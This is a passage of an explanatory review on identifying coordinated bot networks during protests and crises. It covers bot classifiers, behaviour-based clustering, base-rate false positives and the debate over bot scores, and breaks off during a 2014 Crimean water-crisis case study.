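# How Coordinated Bot Networks in Political Protests and Crises Are Identified

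## Bots, coordination and the two ways of searching for a network

A bot network, or botnet, is a set of wholly or partly automated social media accounts that act together, usually for a single operator. Researchers, platforms and journalists look for such networks around street protests, wars and other crises, when a few hundred accounts posting in coordination can make a slogan seem popular or bury a rival one. The number of papers on the subject climbed steeply after July 2018, when Facebook introduced the phrase "coordinated inauthentic behavior". *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 125 of them.

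Facebook's phrase "coordinated inauthentic behavior" combines two claims, that several accounts are acting by arrangement and that somebody is misleading the public about who is behind them. The word "bot" adds a third, that software is running an account. Any of these can be true while the others are false, so evidence for one does not establish the others.

### What the words mean

*Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research* (Cresci, Yang and colleagues, 2023) defines a bot as a social media account that is totally or partially automated. It defines bots by automation rather than by malice or skill at imitating people because whether software posts for an account is a matter of fact, while the other two depend more on the observer. The word "bot" once meant a program that chats with people. Later it also meant a computer that malware had taken over, and security researchers called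 a group of such computers a botnet.

People still confuse the different senses of "bot". In October 2026 Ukrainian drones struck three data centres of the Russian technology company Yandex, and a story spread that the strikes had silenced Russia's propaganda bots. The best evidence for it was a chart showing automated traffic from Yandex's network falling almost to zero. But the bots in that chart were mostly web crawlers, programs that visit pages to index them for a search engine, as Facciani (2026) explained in *The Russian Bots Didn't Disappear. So Why Did the Internet Feel Nicer?* Graphika, a firm that studies online networks, checked and found no notable decline in Russian bots (*Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations*).

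Coordination means that accounts act together by arrangement. Outsiders almost never see the arrangement, so they infer it from co-action, such as two accounts repeatedly posting the same link within a minute of each other. Mannocci and colleagues break coordination into actors, actions and intent, and note that the actions are visible while the intent is usually unknown or deliberately hidden. They list ten working definitions from other papers, such as "a surprising lack of independence" between users, and nearly all describe the visible part. Some definitions are purely relative. In *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter*, Cinelli, Cresci and colleagues (2025) ranked pairs of accounts by how similar their retweets were and called the accounts in the top 1% of pairs coordinated. A rule like this will label some accounts as coordinated in almost any dataset,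 even if nobody arranged anything.

An account or group is inauthentic when it misleads others about who runs it or how many people are involved. The current *Inauthentic Behavior* policy of Meta, Facebook's parent company, describes deception by networks of inauthentic accounts and pages under common control. It reserves the term "coordinated inauthentic behavior" for sophisticated cases in which false identities are central. The definition does not mention automation, so it can cover one person manually running forty invented profiles but not a weather bot that doesn't mislead anyone about who runs it.

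Harm is also a separate question. In their survey, Mannocci and colleagues class people who joined the Arab Spring protests online and hid their identities to escape government surveillance as inauthentic but harmless. One could object that a pseudonym that only withholds a name misleads nobody, and this objection matters a good deal for protests under repressive governments.

### Four cases

| Case | Automated? | Coordinated? | Inauthentic? |
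|---|---|---|---|
| Openly automated news feed | Yes | Not if it posts alone | No |
| Paid human troll team | No | Yes | Yes |
| Fans or activists posting by agreement | No | Yes | No |
| Covert bot network | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The simplest kind of bot is the news feed, which collects headlines and posts them. Its profile makes clear that it is automated, and followers get the headlines they expect. If a broadcaster runs a dozen such feeds and they all post a story at once, they form a coordinated bot network by the definitions above, even though they deceive nobody.

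One example of a troll team comes from Kenya, where young people protested against new taxes in June and July 2024. Amnesty International's *Authorities weaponized social media and digital tools to suppress Gen Z protests* (2025) includes an account from a man who runs paid campaigns on X. He said he belonged to a network of around 20 people who each earned about $190 to $390 a day for pushing pro-government messages into the country's top trends. When protesters made #RutoMustGo popular, referring to President William Ruto, the team responded with #RutoMustGoOn. Although people did this work, it was inauthentic because it made a trend produced by about 20 paid people look like public opinion. The account relies on one pseudonymous informant, and the interior minister replied that the government "does not sanction harassment". Amnesty International also found pro-government networks repeatedly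 posting identical messages, which many people would take as a sign of bots.

Fans and activists coordinate too, often in public. In June 2020 teenagers on TikTok agreed to reserve tickets for a Donald Trump rally in Tulsa, Oklahoma, and not to turn up. Their reservations inflated the expected attendance and left rows of seats empty. Facebook's head of security said the company would not have treated this as coordinated inauthentic behavior, since the teenagers used no fake accounts and did not set out to mislead Facebook's users. They misled the rally's organisers about their plans, but not about who they were.

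A covert bot network has all three properties. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026) describes one such network, the basis of the *fox8* dataset. Its 1,140 accounts used ChatGPT to write their posts and spread cryptocurrency scams, among other things. Such accounts may look normal individually, but as a group they post and interact in highly similar ways.

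Real cases do not always fit a single category. In *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020) searched tweets from around the 2018 US midterm elections for accounts that used identical sequences of hashtags. The largest group on one October day had 404 accounts, all posting through "Backfire Trump", an app that tweeted at the president from its users' accounts whenever gun violence killed someone. The accounts were partly automated and acted in step, but they presumably belonged to real people who had signed up because they agreed with the message. Whether to call them a bot network depends on which of the claims the speaker cares about.

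### Two orders of search

A coordination network is a graph, a diagram of points and lines. Each point, or node, is an account, and each line, or tie, records how often or how closely two accounts acted alike. A cluster is a group of nodes with more or stronger ties to one another than to the rest of the network. A classifier is a program that sorts things into classes, usually after learning from examples that people have labelled. A bot classifier uses an account's profile, posting times, contacts and language to give it a bot score from 0 to 1, and the researcher picks a threshold above which an account counts as a bot. A false positive is a human who scores above the threshold, and a false negative is a bot that scores below it. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives.

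Suppose that six accounts post under the same protest hashtag, and that a classifier gives them these scores:

| Account | Who runs it | Bot score |
|---|---|---|
| A | One hidden operator, with software | 0.8 |
| B | The same operator, with software | 0.7 |
| C | The same operator, with software | 0.3 |
| D | An openly automated traffic-alert feed | 0.9 |
| E | A member of a local union branch | 0.2 |
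| F | Another member of that branch | 0.6 |

The older search goes through the accounts one by one. With a threshold of 0.5, it flags A, B, D and F. C is a false negative and F a false positive, but three of the four flags are right and the classifier has found three of the four bots, which is respectable. The result is much worse when the researcher then treats the suspected bots as a group working together. This supposed network includes a traffic feed and a trade unionist, and it lacks a third of the real network.

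According to *A Survey on Computational Propaganda Detection* (Da San Martino, Cresci and colleagues, 2020), early detectors labelled each account malicious or legitimate in isolation, and researchers then took clusters of malicious accounts to be coordinated. Coordination was thus added "a posteriori", after the fact, instead of being part of the model. This method assumes that every malicious account has features that distinguish it from legitimate ones. Da San Martino and colleagues doubted this for two reasons. Human labellers, whose judgements the classifiers learn from, largely fail to spot sophisticated bots and trolls, and operators change their accounts' behaviour to evade existing detectors.

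The other way of searching starts from behaviour. Suppose the researcher draws a tie between any two accounts that posted at least three of the same links within a minute of each other. A, B and C all share ties because one program supplies their links. E and F share a tie because the two members have agreed to post the branch's links every evening at six. D has no ties. The search returns two clusters, ABC and EF. C is back in a cluster with A and B because its human-looking profile no longer matters.

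The researcher checks for automation only after finding the clusters. The average bot score is 0.6 in the first cluster and 0.4 in the second, a difference too small to support an accusation. The union members are a correct result if the claim is that the accounts are coordinated, but a false positive if the claim is that they are a covert bot network. This search would miss a lone bot, or a set of bots that one operator gives entirely different tasks.

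Pacheco and colleagues designed their method to work whether or not accounts are automated or malicious. They use account names to show why groups matter. A single account changing its name is unremarkable, but several accounts rotating the same names among themselves are unlikely to be doing so by coincidence. Mannocci and colleagues formalise the order as two tasks. Detection examines actions, and characterisation then examines the actors and intentions behind a detected group. They note that researchers commonly compute bot scores at the second stage to estimate how inauthentic a group is. These scores may mislead, because the traffic feed has the highest score of the six but involves no deception, while a team like the Kenyan one could score low throughout.

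A search that starts from behaviour can fail if it looks for the wrong behaviour. Identical text used to be an obvious choice, but *TeleTwin* (2026) notes that language models remove that overlap with no extra effort, because each message in a campaign can be a fresh paraphrase or a translation. Pacheco and colleagues foresaw the problem in 2020 and conjectured that paraphrased posts would still carry the same hashtags. More capable systems may also vary their actions. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) reserves the word "swarm" for several AI agents that hold partly persistent identities, adapt to feedback and pursue a shared aim with some autonomy. This definition excludes a person who uses a language model to manage many accounts.

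### Why protests and crises are hard ground

Searching for similar behaviour relies on the assumption that independent people behave differently. *Beyond Disinformation* (2026), a review, states that legitimate users normally show some uniqueness in what they do online. They show less of it during a protest, when the march has one starting time and one hashtag, and a video of a beating reaches thousands of angry people within the same few minutes. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) uses the term organic synchronisation for users who come to behave similarly without arranging to. Even word-for-word copies can be innocent, because the share button on a news site writes the same post for everyone who presses it. In *The Coordination Assessment*, a guide for investigators from the non-profit EU DisinfoLab, Grégoire (2021) warns that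 networks without coordination, and coordination without a network, are the most common things on social media.

*A Synchronized Action Framework for Responsible Detection of Coordination on Social Media* (Magelinski, Ng and Carley, 2021) analyzed 9.9 million tweets from April to June 2020, collected to study the "Reopen America" protests against pandemic restrictions. It connected accounts that used the same hashtag, link or mention within five minutes. The clearest group was 7News, an Australian news network whose openly affiliated accounts tweet the same stories at the same time. Next came a petition against single-use plastics, whose sponsors included Greenpeace Mexico, and a campaign by Indian tax inspectors for the right to transfer between offices. None of these was covert or related to the protests.

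The evidence of coordination was less clear around the protests themselves. Magelinski and colleagues identified three accounts that pushed the same hashtags at very similar times, one focused on Michigan, one on Minnesota and one on North Carolina. All three wrote original posts and talked with other users, so a bot classifier would probably not have flagged them. The researchers did not claim that the three were working together, and acknowledged that the accounts might have had no contact at all.

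They also considered who could be harmed by a mistake. Police forces already watch social media for signs of protest and have arrested key organisers in advance, so a tool that finds coordinated accounts can also help them find organisers. A hostile party could even make an innocent account look coordinated by building a network around it. To reduce these risks, they looked only for tightly synchronised actions, reasoning that grassroots organisers seldom automate their appeals. This is plausible, but their own detector flagged a petition drive and a staff campaign in its five-minute windows, which suggests that genuine campaigners act in sync more often than they assumed.

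Supporters of a government pose the same difficulty as its opponents. In *It is not all automated and false*, Kermani, Soltani and colleagues (2026) studied Persian tweets from the first two months of the protests that followed the death of Mahsa Amini in Iranian police custody in September 2022. Five coders examined 1,388 pro-government accounts and judged that about 84% were probably not part of a coordinated inauthentic campaign. They judged only 4% to be fake. The sample held only tweets that gained more than 1,000 likes in a day, so it would have missed any obscure bots used to supply those likes. Kermani and colleagues also argue that much of this activity was probably organised, because many real users posted the same religious and patriotic themes in their own words. The tweets alone cannot show whether somebody handed out the themes, since devout supporters of an Islamic government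 might well post blessings on the Prophet in a crisis without being asked.

### Kinds of evidence

No single kind of evidence covers automation, coordination and deception together. Classifier tests measure how well a program reproduces the labels on known accounts, but reveal much less about types of bot that nobody has labelled yet. A case report on a suspected network in one crisis can show what a method finds there, but it can't show that the method was right without independent knowledge of who ran the accounts. Statistical theory can prove that groups are easier to detect than single accounts under stated assumptions, but real accounts may not satisfy those assumptions. Observing events links activity to dates. For example, CSMaP's *How Pro-Regime Bots are Used in Russia to Demobilize Opposition* reports that pro-government bots tweeted more during large street protests. This timing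 is consistent with a deliberate response but does not identify who ordered it. Exposed operations provide the closest thing to verified labels, because a platform or an investigator has already attributed the accounts, often using records that outsiders lack. *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again* (DiResta, 2026) discusses a recent example, X's takedown of a Chinese bot network. Researchers can check a detector against accounts from such operations, but these include only the operations that somebody caught.

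## Tests of classifiers that judge one account at a time

Most bot classifiers rely on supervised learning, which means they learn from labelled examples. The best known is Botometer, which Indiana University's Observatory on Social Media has run since 2014, at first under the name BotOrNot. Elmas (2026), in *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?*, counted about 251 million queries to Botometer between September 2020 and June 2023. Studies of protests often instead use BotHunter, a tool from Carnegie Mellon University.

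### From labelled accounts to a score

The results of these tests depend on how the accounts were labelled. *Botometer 101* (Yang, Ferrara and Menczer, 2022) lists the fourteen collections used for Botometer's fourth version, which total 37,575 bots and 26,442 people. Human coders labelled some of the accounts by inspecting them. Other labels took less work: celebrities were counted as people, while followers bought from a vendor and accounts that declared themselves automated were counted as bots. Nearly half of the bots come from a single collection of spam accounts, and the collection named "political-bots" contains only 62 accounts.

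Botometer turns each account into a list of more than 1,000 numbers, called features, that describe its profile, its contacts, its interactions, the timing of its posts, and the words and emotions in them. These features go into a random forest, a large set of decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the account is less than a month old, and then classifies the account as bot or human. Training selects the tests that best separate the labelled bots from the labelled people.

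To judge a new account, Botometer fetched its 200 latest tweets and recent tweets that mentioned it, calculated the features and ran them through the trees. The more trees returned "bot", the closer the score came to 1. The fourth version used a separate forest for each type of bot in the training data and another for people. Yang and colleagues warn that a score of 0.7 means only that the account looks more bot-like than one with a score of 0.3, not that it has a 70% chance of being a bot.

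BotHunter works on similar principles but lets the researcher choose how much data to use. *Its All in a Name* (Beskow and Carley, 2018) sets out four levels of data. The lowest uses only a user name or the text of one tweet. With a profile and one tweet per account, collecting and processing 250 accounts takes about two seconds. Adding each account's posting history raises this to nearly four minutes, and adding the histories of its contacts raises it to about 20 hours. The higher levels are more accurate, but a protest can involve hundreds of thousands of accounts, so researchers often have to use the lower ones.

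Beskow and Carley also found an easy way to label bots. They searched 433 million tweets for accounts whose names were random strings of fifteen letters and digits, and found 1.7 million such accounts. Of 100 that they checked by hand, 13 were no longer available and the other 87 all appeared automated. However, a classifier trained on these accounts learns only about bots with random names.

*The Foundations of Cyber Social Agents* (Ng, 2026), a Carnegie Mellon doctoral thesis, describes BotBuster, a newer family of classifiers that can score accounts with missing data. The original version gives the profile data, posts, user name, screen name and description to separate neural networks and takes a weighted average of whatever results are available. BotBuster could score every account in eleven datasets, while BotHunter could score 55% and Botometer 52%. Average accuracy on the accounts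 each could score was 72% for BotBuster, 64% for BotHunter and 76% for Botometer. In a later version, the most informative word in an account's description was "bot", which helps identify openly automated accounts but hardly helps with covert ones.

### Which tools still work

Botometer needed fresh tweets, and in 2023 Twitter, soon renamed X, ended free data access for researchers. Public checks fell from about 520 a day in June to none by early July, according to Elmas. The service returned in 2024 as Botometer X. OSoMe's developer notes, *Botometer X Python API*, describe it as an archive of scores calculated from data collected before June 2023. It therefore has no archived score for any account opened since. Users can also get new scores if they supply the data themselves, according to *Botometer Pro Api*, an undated Indiana University catalogue entry.

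The archived scores come from BotometerLite, a simpler model that uses only profile information. They correlate with the full model's scores but are not the same, according to *Botometer V4*, a page from CNetS, the Indiana research centre behind the tool. Researchers do not always notice the change. *Unmasking Superspreaders* (2026), a study of conspiracy theories on X, used Botometer X to find bots. It described the tool as weighing over 1,000 features, including language and network structure, which was true only of the older model.

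BotHunter and BotBuster can process tweets that a researcher already holds, so both can still be used on old collections, but new data is difficult to obtain. Cresci and colleagues note in *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research* that bot operators don't have this problem, because they can run accounts from disposable or virtual phones without the programming interface that researchers relied on.

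### The social spambots of 2017

The best-known demonstration that these methods can fail is *The Paradigm-Shift of Social Spambots* (Cresci, Di Pietro and colleagues, 2017), which studied three groups of Twitter bots that imitated people much better than earlier spam accounts had. One group of 991 supported a candidate for mayor of Rome. The accounts had stolen photographs, invented biographies and thousands of followers, and on most days they posted a few song lyrics or quotations. Whenever the candidate posted a tweet, all of them retweeted it within minutes. The other two groups advertised a phone app and products on Amazon.

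Twitter had removed few of these bots. Between 95% and almost 100% of each group was still online, compared with 96.5% of a sample of genuine accounts. But it had suspended 99% of one group of crude scam bots, so it could remove the obvious cases.

People did no better than the classifiers. Cresci and colleagues paid 247 recruits to sort 4,428 accounts. At least three recruits judged each account, and the majority decided. All the recruits used Twitter and had passed a test on easy examples. They recognised 91% of the older spambots and 92% of the genuine accounts, but only 24% of the new bots.

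The researchers then ran several detection methods on the Rome and Amazon groups, mixed with genuine accounts:

| Method | Rome bots found | Amazon bots found |
|---|---|---|
| BotOrNot, judging single accounts | 21% | 95% |
| A 2013 classifier, judging single accounts | 17% | 41% |
| Clustering accounts by features, mostly of their text | 36% | 31% |
| Clustering accounts by their links, hashtags, mentions and retweets | 94% | 94% |
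| Digital DNA | 97% | 86% |

Digital DNA represents each account's actions as a string of letters, such as one letter for a tweet and another for a retweet, and searches for accounts that share suspiciously long sequences. This method and the clustering by links and retweets did well because the Rome bots stood out only as a group.

The comparison favours group methods, however. The researchers had labelled the new bots by comparing their timelines with one another, which gives an advantage to a method that makes the same comparison. Some of the researchers had also invented digital DNA, and the team got the link-and-retweet method to work only after replacing its clustering algorithm. Clustering by text did badly, so comparing accounts as a group doesn't help if the comparison uses the wrong behaviour. BotOrNot's 95% on the Amazon bots shows that a single-account classifier can do very well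 on some kinds of bots.

### Current detectors on unfamiliar accounts

Botometer's fourth version had an AUC of 0.99, which means it had a 99% chance of scoring a randomly chosen bot higher than a randomly chosen person. The test accounts came from the same collections as the training accounts, but the bots in a new protest may come from an operator whose accounts aren't in any collection.

Qiao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Social Bot Detection via Multi-Granularity Summarization and Domain-Invariant Learning*, trained detectors on thirteen older collections and tested them on two later ones, TwiBot-2020 and the fox8 botnet, which posted text written by a language model. They scored the detectors by macro-F1, which combines missed accounts and false alarms and gives bots and people equal weight. A perfect detector scores 100, and tossing a coin would usually score between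 40 and 50.

A random forest using profile data scored 60 on TwiBot-2020 but only 23 on fox8. A score so far below chance suggests that features that indicated a bot in the older data tended to indicate a human in the newer data. A neural network using only posts scored 80 on fox8 but 49 on TwiBot-2020. General-purpose language models also did poorly when asked directly. GPT-5.4-nano scored 47 on TwiBot-2020 and 39 on fox8, and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 39 and 57.

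Qiao and colleagues' own detector did much better, scoring about 77 on TwiBot-2020 and 94 on fox8. It uses a language model to condense each account's posts into a short description of their themes, mood, style and purpose. A smaller model then learns from these descriptions, with a penalty for keeping information that reveals which collection an account came from, which makes it less likely to memorise the quirks of one botnet. A detector therefore need not perform poorly on unfamiliar accounts, though a score of 77 still means many errors and fox8 is only one botnet.

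Detectors can perform poorly even within one dataset. *Boosting Bot Detection via Heterophily-Aware Representation Learning and Prototype-Guided Cluster Discovery* (2025) divided a collection into ten communities and measured how well detectors trained on one worked on the others. Detectors that learned only from labels and account networks did poorly. Training them first on general patterns, without labels, improved the results. Language is another obstacle, since Botometer's text features work only for English. Ng's multilingual version of BotBuster averaged 83% accuracy, but it was tested on English tweets machine-translated into Chinese, Russian and Arabic, which may be easier to classify than tweets that people wrote in those languages.

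There is little recent data for checking these results. *Social Media Bot Detection Research* (2025), a literature review, lists the field's two main data problems as the lack of current public datasets and the difficulty of labelling accounts accurately. Even Qiao and colleagues' "later" collections date from 2020 and 2023. Nobody knows how well any of these detectors would do on the bots active on X in late 2026.

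### Thresholds and stability

Researchers use very different score thresholds for classifying an account as a bot. Published thresholds for Botometer range from 0.25 to 0.76, according to *Tu crois que c'est vrai ?* (2025), a French study of how people react to fake news. *Duplicating Deceit* (2025), a study of accounts that copy misinformation in India, used a threshold of 0.9 to avoid false positives and found only 44 bots among 5,493 accounts. Ng found that some BotHunter studies used 0.5, some 0.8, and some a range from 0.6 to 0.8. A threshold of 0.70 is common in protest studies.

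Researchers can try many thresholds to see whether a conclusion depends on the one they chose. *Deterrence Effects of Social Media Interventions on Health Misinformation Dissemination* (2026) repeated its calculations at every tenth of a point from 2.5 to 4 on Botometer's five-point scale. This doesn't help with accounts that have no score. A third of the 96,836 accounts in that study had none, and Twitter had suspended 14% of the total. Suspended accounts probably include more bots than average, so an analysis that leaves them out may miss many of the bots.

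Scores also change as an account posts more. To find out how much data BotHunter needs, Ng followed 5,000 accounts for 150 days from September 2020. Each had posted at least 100 tweets about the pandemic or the US election. Ng recalculated their scores as days passed and tweets accumulated, compared each score with the account's first one, and counted how many accounts changed labels at five thresholds between 0.25 and 0.75.

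Label changes peaked at day 10, when 6.3% of the accounts first labelled human and 5.1% of those first labelled bots had switched. Measured by number of tweets, changes peaked at 20 tweets, with 9.1% of the "humans" and 3.9% of the "bots" switching. After that the proportions fell towards zero. Ng therefore recommends at least 10 days or 20 tweets for a stable label, and 20 days or 40 tweets for a stable score. A score needs more data because it can drift without crossing the threshold. The thesis recommends a threshold of 0.70 for BotHunter.

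A classifier can label an account consistently and still be wrong. Ng did not know independently which of the 5,000 accounts were bots, so the experiment can't show that a cutoff of 0.70 correctly separates bots from people. The accounts were also unusually active. Many people who join a protest hashtag for one weekend post fewer than 20 times, and their labels will be unstable unless the researcher also collects their earlier posts.

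### When bots are rare

Even a fairly accurate classifier raises many false alarms if most accounts belong to people. Suppose 100,000 accounts post about a protest, 5% of them are bots, and the classifier catches 80% of the bots but wrongly flags 5% of the people. It would flag 4,000 bots and 4,750 people, so more than half of the flagged accounts would belong to people.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
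|---|---|---|---|
| Bots | 4,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| People | 4,750 | 90,250 | 95,000 |
| Total | 8,750 | 91,250 | 100,000 |

Only 4,000 of the 8,750 flagged accounts, or 46%, are bots. In general, if *p* is the proportion of accounts that are bots, *s* the proportion of bots caught and *f* the proportion of people wrongly flagged, the share of flagged accounts that are bots is *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*). With the same classifier, this share would be 80% if a fifth of all accounts were bots, and 14% if only one in a hundred were. The share can be low even when the AUC is high, because AUC does not depend on how rare bots are. Botometer's training collections contain more bots than people, unlike the accounts posting under an ordinary hashtag.

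Botometer's developers tried to correct for this with the Complete Automation Probability, which combines the score with an estimate of how common bots are on Twitter. In Yang and colleagues' example, a raw score of 0.96 corresponds to a probability of 90%, so one in ten accounts scoring above 0.96 is a person. Other studies used thresholds between 0.25 and 0.76, and people should make up a larger share of the accounts above those. The correction also assumes that bots are as common in the researcher's data as on Twitter as a whole, but their prevalence around a particular protest is often what the researcher is trying to measure.

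Yang and colleagues call that one in ten a "false positive rate", but the term usually means the proportion of people whom the classifier flags, which is 5% in the table. The proportion of flagged accounts that belong to people is 54%. Anyone who confuses these two figures will think the list of suspects includes far fewer people than it does.

The researcher might then discard the unflagged accounts and search for clusters among the remaining 8,750. This helps if the wrongly flagged people have nothing in common, because few of them will form clusters. But a classifier tends to flag people who have new accounts, post rapidly and mostly share other people's messages, and many activists do all three during a protest. Suppose a campaign has 200 such activists and the classifier flags 40% of them instead of 5%. The 80 who remain still post the same links at the same times, so the search returns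 them as a cluster. They are coordinated and have high bot scores, but none of them is a bot. The researcher can't cite the high scores as confirmation, because the filter kept only accounts with high scores.

Keeping only the flagged accounts also breaks up real bot networks, because a tie between two bots remains only if the classifier flags both. If it catches 80% of a network's accounts and its misses are independent, it keeps 64% of the ties. With BotOrNot's 21% success rate on the Rome bots, about 206 of the 991 accounts would have remained, with about 4% of the original ties.

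### The dispute over bot scores

Some critics conclude that political researchers should not trust bot scores at all. In 2022 Gallwitz and Kreil tested a popular detector on members of the US Congress and Nobel laureates to show how often it mistook real people for bots. They also examined accounts that earlier political studies had counted as bots, reported that essentially none were bots, and called the whole field "fundamentally flawed". In 2023 Hays and colleagues showed that trivial classifiers with as few as four features could do well on standard datasets, which suggests that high test scores may reflect how researchers collected the accounts rather than any general difference between bots and people. Others had already objected that the same account can get different labels at different times.

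This account of the critics comes from *Demystifying Misconceptions*, in which Cresci and colleagues try to refute them. The group is hardly neutral, since it includes Yang and Menczer, who co-wrote *Botometer 101*, and several of the researchers behind the 2017 study.

They reply that staff often run politicians' accounts with dedicated software, so a high score may be correct, and that famous people are in any case a poor sample of Twitter's users. They also accuse Gallwitz and Kreil of shifting definitions, for example by classifying accounts as human even when they post news headlines automatically. In one re-examination, they say, the two critics used a different set of accounts from the original study's and checked only 0.04% of them by hand.

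These objections are fair, but the one about politicians makes bot counts easy to misread. If a senator's account counts as a bot because an assistant schedules the posts, the account of a trade union or a protest group may count as one too. Most readers of a study that reports "20% bots" around a protest will imagine fake people. Under the definition that Cresci and colleagues defend, some or all of those accounts could belong to real people or organizations that automate their posts.

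Cresci and colleagues argue that some of the simple classifiers tested by Hays and colleagues had an unfair advantage, because one feature was whether Twitter had verified an account, which was also a criterion for selecting and labelling some of the data. They add that nobody could build a fully representative collection of bots, because operators hide and each botnet has its own peculiarities. Finally, they point out that Hays and colleagues tested only supervised classifiers, so the results don't apply to methods that examine groups. They concede, however, that supervised classifiers, which include Botometer, BotHunter and BotBuster, are known to generalise poorly.

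The defenders show that the critics are wrong to dismiss these detectors entirely. Platforms have used academic detectors to remove large numbers of malicious accounts, and some research findings agreed with removals that platforms made independently. But researchers cannot infer from a detector's success against one botnet how many of the accounts it flags in another dataset are people.

Cresci and colleagues recommend trying several thresholds, comparing detectors and checking some of the results by hand. This can expose obvious mistakes, but people missed three-quarters of the new bots in the 2017 experiment when judging accounts themselves. The same weakness affects Gallwitz and Kreil's claim to have found almost no bots by inspecting accounts. *Tu crois que c'est vrai ?* examined all 272 accounts in its sample that scored above 0.4 on Botometer and removed none, citing the tool's record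 of false positives.

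## A case report: the 2014 Crimean water crisis

Researchers can also look for bots without a classifier, by reading tweets and judging whether people could have produced them. Agarwal, Al-khateeb and colleagues (2017) did this with tweets about a water shortage in Crimea in *Examining the Use of Botnets and Their Evolution in Propaganda Dissemination*, then mapped which suspected bots followed one another. *Understanding Strategic Information Manoeuvres in Network Media to Advance Cyber Operations* (Al-Khateeb and Agarwal, 2016) describes the same tweets and includes some details missing from the later study.

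### The dispute over the canal

Before Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014, the peninsula got more than 80% of its water through the North Crimean Canal, which runs 400 kilometres from the Dnieper River in southern Ukraine. In April Ukraine cut the flow from its usual spring level of 90 cubic metres a second to 7, the lowest level technically possible, as Hobson (2014) reported in *Water War With Ukraine to Devastate Crimean Harvest*. Russia's agriculture minister expected farmers to lose some or all of the harvest on 120,000 hectares. By early May the rice crop had failed, according to The Moscow Times (2014).

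Ukrainian officials explained the restrictions by saying that Crimea owed money for earlier deliveries and that no contract existed for new ones. They also denied any political motive and blamed the construction of a water-measuring structure, according to World's Water's *Ukraine accused of cutting water supply*. According to Kyiv Post (2014), Crimea's first deputy prime minister replied that Crimea had repeatedly sent the contract papers and that Ukraine had refused to sign them. TASS, the Russian state news agency, quoted Crimea's prime minister calling the restrictions an "act of sabotage". Some pro-Russian blogs suggested that Ukraine was colluding with the West against the will of Crimeans.

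The core of the accusation was true, since Ukraine did restrict the water. Michigan Public's *Russia has achieved at least 1 of its war goals* (2022) describes the blocking of the canal as retaliation for the annexation. A tweet blaming Ukraine for the shortage could therefore suit Russia and still be true.

Al-Khateeb and Agarwal identify the article that the suspected bots promoted as a BBC report, headlined "Russia fears Crimea water shortage as supply drops", which another website had copied and presented as its own. The 2017 study describes the bots' material as anti-Western and pro-Russian, but does not mention that the BBC wrote the article.

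### Six anomalies in the tweets

The team collected tweets from 29 April to 21 July 2014. The dataset contained 1,361 tweets from 588 accounts and 118,601 "relations" (follows, mentions, replies and tweets). The team noticed six anomalies and took them as signs of automation. Some are visible in a single account, while others can be seen only by comparing accounts.

| Anomaly | Visible in one account? | Visible by comparing accounts? |
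|---|---|---|
| Different accounts posted identical tweets that were not retweets | No | Yes |
| Many tweets appeared within a very short time | Only if one account posted them | Yes |
| Every tweet had a shortened link to the same article | Only as repetition by that account | Yes |
| Every tweet began and ended with a hashtag | Yes | Yes |
| The hashtags named cities, states or countries unrelated to the text | Yes | Yes |
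| Accounts with Arabic names gave no location, while accounts with other names gave locations in the Middle East | No | Yes |

An account with an Arabic name and no location is ordinary, and so is one with an English name and a location in Dubai. The profile pattern is suspicious only because it held across many accounts, as if a program had filled in the profiles according to a rule.

Inhuman speed could have been the best evidence of automation, since a single account can show it. The researchers call the pace "humanly impossible", but neither paper gives a posting rate for any account. The accounts averaged only 2.3 tweets each over twelve weeks, so most contributed too few tweets to show a sustained pace. The bursts probably came from many accounts posting at once. Several hundred people could do that too, though they would be unlikely to choose the same words. The average is also far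 below the 20 tweets per account that Ng recommends for a stable BotHunter label, so a classifier using only this collection would have had trouble labeling the accounts reliably.

The bots may have added hashtags that many people follow in order to reach those people, a motive that the 2017 study suggests and calls "hashtag latching". Al-Khateeb and Agarwal instead say that the bots used "misdirection", which they describe as posting unrelated news under a hashtag about the crisis. But in the tweets they list, the bots did the opposite, adding unrelated place names as hashtags to news about the crisis. Hashtag latching fits those tweets better and doesn't require any attempt to distract people.

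The study classified the accounts as bots in large part because their identical tweets and shared link showed that they were acting alike. It is therefore not a clean example of the older approach, which looks for bots first and coordination second, although it appears to follow that order. "Automated" and "coordinated" are also not separate findings here, since both depend largely on the same observations.

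Software is still a likely explanation for the tweets, because hundreds of people are unlikely to have independently placed the same sentence between the names of two random places. A small team could have done it by hand with a template, as the paid Kenyan team might have, but the work would have been extremely tedious.

A bigger problem is how the researchers chose the tweets. Their starting keywords were "Ukraine", "Ukraine Crisis" and three terms for the Euromaidan protest movement. None of these mentions Crimea or water, although the list then grew automatically. Twelve weeks of war must have produced far more than 1,361 tweets matching "Ukraine", and those tweets cannot all have linked to one article, so the researchers must have narrowed the collection. They say they looked for the blog posts that spread most on Twitter, so they may have kept only the tweets that shared one such post,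 but neither paper explains this step.

If they did select tweets by their link, that selection produced the third anomaly. It could also partly explain the first, if people used the website's share button. For comparison, the researchers could have collected tweets linking to another article about Crimea, from a website nobody suspected, and counted how many of the six anomalies appeared there.

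### Clusters in the follower network

Al-Khateeb and Agarwal next looked at who followed whom among the 588 accounts and reported 1,584 ties, less than 0.5% of the 345,156 possible. Most of the 118,601 relations presumably led to accounts outside the collection. The network had three disconnected parts. The researchers set aside the two small ones, a chain of accounts and a part linked only in pairs, and applied Girvan-Newman clustering to the largest.

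This algorithm, published in 2002, finds groups by removing the ties between them. It finds the shortest path between every two accounts and counts how many of these paths use each tie. A tie that joins two groups gets a high count because few other ties connect them. The algorithm removes the tie with the highest count, recalculates the counts, and repeats, breaking the network into smaller and smaller pieces.

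Suppose six accounts form two groups of three. All the accounts within a group are connected to each other, and a single tie joins the groups. Nine pairs have one account in each group, and the shortest path between each pair uses the joining tie. No other tie is on more than four shortest paths, so the algorithm removes the joining tie first, which separates the two groups.

Left to run, it would go on removing ties until every account stood alone, so researchers need a way to decide which division to keep. They commonly use modularity, which compares the share of ties that fall inside clusters with the share expected if the same accounts had formed their ties at random:

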